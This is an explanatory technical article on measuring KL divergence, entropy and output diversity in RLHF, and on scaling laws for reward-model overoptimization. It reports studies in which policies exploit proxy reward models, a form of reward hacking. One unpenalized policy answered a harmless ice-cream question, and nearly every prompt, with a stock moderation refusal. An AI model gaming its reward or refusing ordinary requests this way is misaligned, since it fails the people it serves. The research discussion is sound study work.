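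Some software also clips log-ratios, replacing any value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the average. Tang and colleagues point out that this reduces noise but introduces an error that more samples can't remove. The error also grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. If log-ratios are normally distributed, as in Schulman's example, and the threshold is 10 nats, a true KL divergence of 10 is measured as 8.2 and a true value of 20 as 9.8, so the curve seems to level off even though the real divergence has doubled. If entropy keeps falling, the two measures will seem to disagree. When measuring, it is safer to leave the ratios unclipped and look at the extreme responses individually. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

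### The best-of-n formula and its limits

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, so no model supplies the probability of a selected response. Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence from n instead:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues used this formula for their best-of-n experiments. It gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

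The formula follows from giving each response a rank u, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. The rank of a single random response from the reference policy is uniformly distributed, with density 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n sampling to its probability under the reference policy. The log of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n responses, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

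The derivation treats rank as continuous, so it is exact only if no single response has appreciable probability and no two responses tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their example is a policy that produces one of two answers with equal probability. Even with a large n, best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

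Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent responses are identical. For n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if that probability is less than about 5 in 100 million. For n = 60,000, it has to be less than about 1.4 in 100 billion. Free-form replies of a hundred tokens may well meet these conditions, but short factual answers will not. The proof assumes that all rewards differ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mroueh later reached similar bounds without that assumption, which matters when a checker marks answers only as right or wrong.

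Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator for cases where the formula is too high. It also uses the selected response's probability under the reference policy, and its value never exceeds the formula's. They conjecture that on average it doesn't fall below the true KL divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

The KL formula works for any reward model, since a response's rank is uniformly distributed whatever the reward model prefers. Entropy has no corresponding formula, because it also depends on whether the high-ranking responses were likely to begin with. For best-of-2 in the four-answer example, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats however the answers are ranked. If the reward model ranks them from most to least likely, the actual KL divergence is 0.17 nats and the entropy falls by 0.48. If it ranks them in the reverse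 order, the KL divergence is 0.14 nats and the entropy rises by 0.16.

Researchers can still estimate the entropy of best-of-n from samples. It equals the mean surprisal of the selected responses under the reference policy minus the KL divergence. Estimating the mean surprisal takes only one scoring pass, and the best-of-n formula gives the KL divergence wherever that formula is accurate.

### Entropy and response length

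Researchers usually measure a trained policy's entropy as the average token entropy. At each position in a sampled response, the software computes the entropy of the next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary, then averages over positions, responses and prompts. Xu and colleagues define policy entropy this way, as do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *No Free Lunch*. In Xu and colleagues' GRPO run, entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, fell sharply within 50 training steps and then settled near zero.

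Averaging entropy within each response first gives short and long responses equal weight. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average entropy of 1 nat, and another has 90 tokens with an average of 0.2. The mean of the two averages is 0.6, but the mean over all 100 tokens is 0.28. Software may use either method, so switching libraries can change the reported entropy even when the model's entropy is the same.

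A version that needs less computation uses only the chosen tokens. It divides the negative log-probability of a response by the response's length. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity with its sign reversed as a training reward. If all responses have the same length, this has the same expected value as the full-vocabulary average, with more noise. If their lengths vary, the two can differ widely. For example, a policy might reply with the single token "No" 10% of the time and otherwise recite one fixed response of 100 tokens. Its full-vocabulary average is 0.035 nats per token, but the sampled version averages 0.23, because the short response has a high negative log-probability that is divided by a length of only one.

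The total entropy of a response, which is the sum of its token entropies without division by length, doesn't have this problem. Its average is exactly the entropy of the policy over whole responses. The sampled version, the negative log-probability of the response, has the same average, which is 0.325 nats in the example above. The identity with KL divergence per response also holds only for the total.

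However, the total depends heavily on length. If training doubles the length of responses from 100 tokens to 200 and the average stays at 0.5 nats per token, the total rises from 50 nats to 100. If the average also falls to 0.4, the total rises only to 80, so entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token but rises by 30 nats per response. The average reflects how predictable each step is, while the total reflects how many different responses the policy might give.

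### Measuring output diversity

Researchers can measure output diversity from text alone, even when a model doesn't expose its probabilities. The oldest metrics compare wording. *Distinct n-grams* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number. The responses "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so the ratio is 0.67. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the ratio tends to fall as responses lengthen. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, use a version for four-word sequences that adjusts for the expected number of different sequences.

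*Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many word sequences it shares with human translations. Self-BLEU scores each response against the others to the same prompt and averages the results, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity.

*Embedding distance* is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate model turns each response into a vector, placing similar texts close together, and the metric is the average distance between pairs of vectors. Paraphrases that share few words can still score as similar, but nonsense may score as diverse. When Shypula and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3.1 to write programs, the base model had the highest diversity by embedding distance even though very few of its programs were valid.

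The most direct way to measure diversity is to count distinct meanings. Shypula and colleagues run each program on a set of test inputs and treat two programs as equivalent if all their outputs match. They then divide the number of distinct valid programs by the number of samples. Creative writing has no such test, so they ask a language model to judge how much pairs of stories overlap. Wording can become less varied while meanings do not, so it is best to report the diversity of both.

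The number of distinct meanings per response depends on the number of responses. A policy that chooses evenly between two meanings scores 0.75 on average with two responses but only 0.2 with ten. Shypula and colleagues noticed this problem when comparing sets with different numbers of valid programs, and switched to the share of pairs that differ in meaning. For the policy with two meanings, that share averages 0.5 for any number of responses. Their version for programs also counts a pair as different if exactly one of the two is valid, so a policy that wrote the same program every time but broke it half the time would still score about 0.5.

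These metrics usually compare responses to the same prompt and average the results over prompts. Diversity across prompts can be very different. A policy that gives each prompt its own fixed answer has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across prompts. If a policy instead ignores the prompt and picks at random from five stock replies, five responses to one prompt will typically contain three or four different replies, but responses to 500 prompts will contain only five. Entropy per response measures variation for a given prompt, so it should be compared with diversity within a prompt.

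Even then, entropy can be low while diversity of meaning is high, or the reverse. Suppose a policy begins its answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, then gives a fixed 99-token argument for that answer. Its average entropy is only 0.007 nats per token, yet half the answers contradict the other half. Now suppose a policy always makes the same argument but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its average entropy is a hundred times higher, at 0.69 nats per token, but every response means the same thing. Total entropy also grows with response length, so a low average per token can still allow many different responses. At 0.01 nats per token, which would look like zero on most plots, a 1,000-token response has 10 nats of entropy, as much as an even choice among about 22,000 responses.

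### Cost and noise

Generating the responses is usually the most expensive step, and all the measures share it. They differ in what they require afterwards.

| Measure | Additional work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL, chosen tokens only | A scoring pass under each policy | Noisy early in a run |
| KL, full vocabulary | The same passes, with a sum over the vocabulary at each position | Needs both full distributions at once |
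| Entropy, full vocabulary | A scoring pass under the trained policy | Average and total respond differently to length |
| Distinct n-grams, self-BLEU | Text comparison without a model | Paraphrases count as variety |
| Embedding distance | A pass through an embedding model | Unreliable on incoherent text |
| Distinct meanings | Running programs or judging pairs | Expensive, and can miss rare meanings |

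A KL divergence estimate is noisiest relative to its value when the divergence is small. If log-ratios follow Schulman's normal example, 1,000 independent responses estimate a divergence of 10 nats with a standard error of about 0.14 nats, or 1.4%. At 0.1 nats, the standard error is about 0.014 nats, or 14%. The full-vocabulary version is therefore most useful near the start of a run, when the divergence is still small.

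Judging meaning takes more work because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Twenty responses to a prompt make 190 pairs, so 500 prompts would require 95,000 judgements for each checkpoint. Shypula and colleagues reduced the work by judging only 32 random pairs from each set of stories. Using fewer responses reduces it further, but a meaning that appears in 5% of the policy's responses will be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time.

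### Mistakes that distort the comparison

The easiest mistake is to compare KL divergence per response with entropy per token. Suppose training doubles the length of responses from 100 to 200 tokens while KL divergence stays at 0.1 nats per token and entropy at 0.4. A plot with mixed units would show KL divergence rising from 10 to 20 nats and entropy staying flat, as if the policy had drifted a long way without losing any variety, when only the response length has changed. Plotting both measures per token and per response, alongside mean response length, makes this visible.

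KL divergence and entropy loss can also seem to disagree only because they are measured from different starting points. Lambert notes that the reference policy is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead of the instruction-tuned model. If a researcher measures KL divergence from that checkpoint but entropy loss from the instruction-tuned model, the entropy loss includes training that the KL divergence leaves out. The same happens if a run changes its reference policy to the current model partway through, which resets the KL divergence to zero but doesn't change the entropy.

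Sampling noise can make the KL divergence and entropy estimates move together even when the policy hasn't changed. Both k1 and the sampled entropy use the trained policy's log-probability for the same responses. If a batch happens to include unusually probable responses, the entropy estimate falls and the KL estimate often rises. Estimating KL divergence on one half of the responses and entropy on the other removes this link, provided that the halves contain different prompts. Curves from training logs have a related problem, because each step uses new prompts and a batch of unusual prompts can shift both measures at once.

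A high correlation over a single run is weak evidence. KL divergence and entropy loss both usually start near zero and grow, and any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. A stricter test compares the changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next, or compares several runs at the same KL divergence to see whether their entropy losses match.

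## Finding where gold reward peaks on a KL axis

A researcher can measure KL divergence and gold reward at a series of checkpoints, fit a curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and calculate where gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues developed this method in 2022, and their curve for best-of-n predicted results they had not yet collected. But the KL divergence at the peak also depends on the reward model, the preference data and the optimization method, so a stopping point from one project can be badly wrong for another.

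### The original experiment

Stiennon and colleagues plotted labelers' preferences against KL divergence in 2020, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plotted proxy reward against the square root of KL divergence in 2022. Gao and colleagues later used a gold reward model in place of human labelers, which let them measure enough points to fit equations to such curves.

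Gao and colleagues used the same kind of prompts as InstructGPT, mostly instructions for everyday language tasks. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers used the gold model to label the proxies' training data, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then optimized the policies against the proxies with best-of-n and with PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in every PPO run except those that tested the penalty.

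For best-of-n, they generated one large pool of responses to each prompt and reused it for every value of n. They ranked the pool by proxy score, then calculated the average gold reward of the top-ranked response over every possible subset of size n. For example, a pool of four contains six possible pairs when n = 2. The first-ranked response has the higher proxy score in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the fourth in none, so the estimate weights their gold rewards by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0.

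After the runs, the researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore roughly one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gold reward R followed a different curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the two laws are

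best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. A larger α makes the reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but gave much worse predictions at high KL divergence. A power law also fixes it but adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

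The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd.

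The table applies these formulas to invented coefficients. The last column shows the KL divergence at which gold reward falls back to its starting value.

| Method | α | β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Peak gold reward | KL where R returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
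| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

By the usual best-of-n formula, the peak at 4 nats corresponds to n ≈ 147 and the peak at 6.25 nats to n ≈ 1,400. For each method, β is a fifth lower in the second row than in the first. The KL divergence at the peak rises by about half for best-of-n but nearly triples for reinforcement learning, where it depends exponentially on α/β.

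This makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to locate from early data. Dividing the law by d gives R/d = α − β log d, which is linear in log d, so in principle two measurements determine both coefficients. Suppose the true coefficients are α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a researcher measures gold reward at d = 1 and d = 2, where the true values are 1 and 1.31. An error of 0.05 in the second measurement moves the fitted peak from 7.4 nats to 5.6 if the measurement is too low, or to 10.1 if it is too high. More checkpoints reduce the error, especially if some lie beyond the peak, but collecting those requires overoptimizing the policy.

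Stopping somewhat early sacrifices little gold reward. Under the reinforcement learning law, a run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence ends with 85% of the maximum gain in gold reward, while one that stops at four times the peak's KL ends with 61%. These percentages are the same for any α and β. For best-of-n, the corresponding figures are 75% and zero. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

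### What the curves predicted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results fell close to the curve. The team also fitted the reinforcement learning law to the early part of their runs and compared it with the rest, but this test is weaker because they had already seen later data when they chose the law's form.

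The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all sizes, and β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. With a larger proxy, the gold reward therefore peaks at a higher value and a higher KL divergence, as in the last two rows of the table. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as greater robustness to responses unlike those in the training data.

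Training on more preference comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

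Policy size had little effect on where gold reward peaked. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. If this holds in general, a developer could use a small policy to find the peak with less compute, then set a KL limit for a large policy based on it. The evidence is thin, though, because Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, first with a 12-million-parameter proxy and then, with similar results, with a 3-billion-parameter one.

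### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

At the same KL divergence, PPO and best-of-n had done very different amounts of optimization. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for its gold reward to peak and then decline.

Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy because it only picks among responses sampled from that policy. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. PPO starts each update from the policy produced by the last one, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long had about four times the KL divergence. Along the ideal path of tilted policies, KL divergence also grows quadratically near the start.

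For this reason, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They give two reasons why it can mislead even in principle. One is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward model's score. Suppose a policy chooses between two synonyms at each of 20 points in a response, and training reverses its preference at each point from 80–20 to 20–80. Each reversal adds 0.83 nats of KL, for a total of 16.6, but both rewards could stay unchanged.

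A policy can also change in an important way while its average KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the trained policy always gives a disastrous response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. The KL divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but if nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is only 0.014 nats.

Gold reward can be plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, since both methods directly increase proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues did this, the curves for PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO still needed a higher proxy reward early on to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

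The scale of proxy reward depends on how the reward model was trained, while KL divergence at least has the same unit in every run. A developer who stops at a fixed proxy reward would therefore need to find the right value again for each new reward model, and Gao and colleagues had to recalibrate their proxies before comparing them. They also couldn't find an equation that fitted proxy reward well, and their best attempts underestimated it at high KL divergence.

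### The KL penalty as early stopping

Penalizing KL divergence can keep a policy from reaching the range where gold reward falls, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had no other benefit. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies with different penalties and found that gold reward depended only on the KL divergence reached. A run with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as a run without one, but settled at some point along it. Ending the unpenalized run at that point would have given the same gold reward.

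The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This suggests that it brought PPO closer to the ideal path of tilted policies, which have the highest possible proxy reward for their KL divergence. But gold reward did not measurably increase, so the gap between the two rewards widened.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. PPO also slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy by keeping each update small. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

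Later researchers have mostly plotted the peak without stating its KL divergence, so their results give ranges and bounds more often than exact values. The results are more informative about what moves the peak.

### Label noise and ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. The overall pattern matched the earlier results.

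Because human labelers often disagree, Coste and colleagues also trained proxies on data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They had trouble observing any overoptimization under best-of-n with clean labels, even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but it appeared within that range when the labels were noisy. Label noise moved the peak to a lower KL, which matters because the labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were consistent, unlike those from humans.

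Random variation in training also moved the peak. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Some led to overoptimization under best-of-n, but the one with the highest validation loss did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, but among these near-identical proxies, validation loss did not predict which ones would lead to overoptimization. A developer who retrains a reward model on the same data therefore can't assume that gold reward will peak at the same KL as before.

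The main purpose of the study was to test whether combining the five proxies into an ensemble prevents overoptimization. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five

Averaging the five proxies' scores still led to overoptimization under best-of-n when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not, at any n tested. A response that one proxy scores too highly can raise the average, but it raises the lowest score only if all five score it too highly. With these two methods, any peak in gold reward was beyond 8.4 nats.

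Under PPO, the same two methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward, and the results stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final gold reward was much lower. This would be expected if the penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may also keep the policy from reaching the peak.

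Most of the PPO runs stayed below a reported KL divergence of 150, but this figure may not be comparable with Gao and colleagues' axis because Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence with k2, which overstates large divergences. If they applied k2 to whole responses and the log-ratios were normally distributed as in Schulman's example, a true divergence of 16 nats would be reported as about 150. If they applied it to each token and added up the results, the error could be much smaller. A developer who copied a KL limit from their plots without using the same estimator could let a run go far past the intended divergence.

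### Training without a separate reward model

Gold reward can also peak when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference methods rearrange the formula for the tilted policy to solve for the reward. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward of each response equals β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the labelers' choices.

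Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the direct alignment methods direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC on the Reddit summarization task. They trained policies of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of β each. In place of a gold reward model, they had GPT-4 judge how often a policy's summary beat the human-written one.

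For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak constraints on KL divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, KL divergence kept growing while the win rate fell.

The training objective was one of two things that moved the peak. DPO's loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so moving further from the reference policy can always reduce it. IPO's loss instead targets a fixed gap and penalizes overshooting. IPO usually ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO for the same β, and with the largest policy it showed little or no overoptimization.

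The other factor was model size. The 1-billion-parameter policy reached much higher KL divergences and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest policy was the least prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference, but that a larger reward model delayed the peak. These results don't necessarily conflict, because in direct preference training the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model.

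The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n law plus a constant, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support using the square root of KL divergence as the axis, but they don't show which curve to use. The two curves can peak at different places, and the measurements were not precise enough to choose between them. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so a rate near 50% had a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

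Rafailov and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence in the other direction, averaging over preferred responses from the dataset instead of the trained policy's own responses, and found a similar rise followed by a fall. Training statistics were less useful. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied rewards had little or no correlation with the win rate, and the training loss predicted it no better.

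A policy can overoptimize even without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an example of three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. The best fit is any policy that gives the first two equal probability. One such policy splits all the probability between them, and another gives nearly all of it to the third response, whose quality is unknown. Both fit the preference data equally well, although their KL divergences from a sensible reference policy would be very different.

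### Repeated rounds of training

If the peak comes from using a reward model on unfamiliar responses, collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses should push it back. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would predict for this. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d evenly over k rounds, with a new reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up from round to round, the final gold reward is

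R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at k times its old distance, or k² times its old KL divergence, with k times the reward. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would move the peak from 7.4 to 118 nats and raise it from 1.36 to 5.4. Gao and colleagues expected this scaling to fail for large k, because each round would then cover too short a distance for the law to apply.

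In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. They used proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Most of their results combine eight random seeds.

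In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. If the initial policy scored zero and the reinforcement learning law held, the peak would have been at about 27 nats, since under that law reward returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Neither assumption is certain, so this is only a rough estimate. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, so policy quality at the same KL divergence can differ greatly between rounds.

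Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far delayed the decline most. Its advantage over using only the latest preferences, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was greatest between 50 and 200 nats. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

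Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started every round from the original fine-tuned policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, each round began at an already high KL divergence, and the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Gao and colleagues' formula describes this second approach, which did far worse than the formula would predict. But this was not a fair test, because each round ran for a fixed number of steps and the first had already gone well past the peak. A developer who stopped each round earlier might get closer to the predicted gain.

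### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects their coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the gain in average gold reward is at most

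σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the probability that any given response would suitably answer a particular prompt. It represents how well comparisons made on one prompt carry over to others.

The two terms are separate limits, one set by KL divergence and the other by the data. Shifting a normal distribution upward by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/2σ² nats, so K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues saw the same square-root growth early in their runs. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and in this model the comparisons give no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of m normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above average.

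Increasing the KL divergence beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this upper limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the cutoff is 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt, but only 6.4 nats if one response in a thousand does. Ten times as much data adds at most 2.3 nats. Doubling the cutoff would require roughly squaring the number of relevant comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in a larger version of the 2022 experiment. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n and tilted policies. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It held for noisy labels and both optimization methods, and it fit better than formulas in which the gain grows with M or its square root.

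The formula estimates where extra KL divergence stops being worthwhile, but its curve levels off and never falls, so it can't locate the peak or predict how steep the decline will be. It also needs a value for p, which a developer would have to infer from how gold reward changes with the amount of data. And real reward models learn general features of good responses, so they can often judge responses that no labeler has seen.

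The cutoff also assumes that the policy uses its KL divergence efficiently, as best-of-n and tilting do. A cutoff of 6.4 nats is usable for best-of-n, where it corresponds to n ≈ 1,600. PPO is less efficient because much of its KL divergence comes from changes that have little to do with the reward. If the 1,000 prompts in Wolf and colleagues' first round supplied one comparison each, the cutoff would be at most 7.6 nats, yet their gold reward did not turn negative until about 200 nats. A KL limit for PPO therefore has to come from PPO runs.

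## Checking whether KL and entropy move together

If entropy falls whenever KL divergence rises, a limit on KL divergence also protects the variety of a policy's outputs. This appears to be the usual pattern in RLHF, but in one set of experiments entropy rose in the overoptimized runs, and in another, policies collapsed onto a single answer despite a KL penalty. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers often report penalty strength and text diversity instead of KL divergence and entropy.

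### Runs that drift and lose variety

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with and without a KL penalty. Its method replaces PPO with supervised training. The policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, and training makes the response that the reward model scores highest more likely. The updated policy then repeats this on the next prompt, so the method resembles best-of-16 applied repeatedly to a changing model.

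With a penalty coefficient of 0, the policy earned the highest rewards, but its responses became very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower and the responses stayed almost as varied as the original model's. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one unpenalized policy replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave much the same reply to nearly every prompt from a set written to provoke harmful answers. This was overoptimization as well as collapse, since the reply does not answer the question about ice cream.

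Mukobi and colleagues compare the runs by penalty coefficient, not by measured KL divergence, but the unpenalized policy must have diverged far from the original model on such prompts. If the original model would answer the ice cream question with the moderation notice one time in 100,000, a policy that always does so has a KL divergence of 11.5 nats on that prompt.

Their diversity measure also differs from entropy. They used METEOR, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one, to compare pairs of responses from the same dataset. The two responses generally answer different prompts, so the measure detects when the policy gives the same stock reply to every prompt, but not when its responses to a single prompt become less varied.

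In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead measured diversity among responses to the same prompt. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train four models to summarize Reddit posts, then sampled 10 summaries for each of 2,000 posts. The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. Higher embedding similarity means the summaries differ less in meaning.

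| Model | Distinct n-grams, before | After | Embedding similarity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Proxy reward rose for all four models, and both wording and meaning became less varied. KL divergence from the starting model also rose, since it is zero at the start by definition. But the results cover only the start and end of training, so they can't show whether these changes happened at similar rates in between.

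Policies that gain similar amounts of reward can also lose different amounts of variety. Sun and colleagues trained a second set of policies with a curiosity bonus. A small network predicts how the model's internal state will change after the next token, and the policy receives the bonus when the prediction is poor and the token was not the policy's most likely choice. As the network learns, familiar choices stop producing the bonus. With this bonus, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a proxy reward of 1.17, compared with 1.14 under ordinary RLHF, but its distinct n-grams score was 0.24 instead of 0.17. The smaller Gemma model showed the same pattern.

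### Entropy that rises with KL divergence

The best-documented exception comes from *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, in which Çağatan and Akgün removed the KL penalty and paid the policy for entropy instead. The policy trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − (α/|y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α is the entropy coefficient. The second term is the bonus, which is larger for responses that the policy itself considers unlikely. Dividing by length stops the policy from collecting a bigger bonus simply by writing more. Because α is constant within a run, a rising bonus means that entropy per token is rising, at least as this sampled estimate measures it.

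The experiments used Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the Reddit summarization task with six values of α from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged how often a policy's summary beat the human-written one. The outcome depended mostly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
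|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tested |

Training stayed stable at 10⁻⁶ when a KL penalty replaced the entropy bonus. Among the runs with the entropy bonus, the bonus shrank in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones. KL divergence rose in both groups, so it moved with entropy loss in the stable runs and against it in the overoptimized ones.

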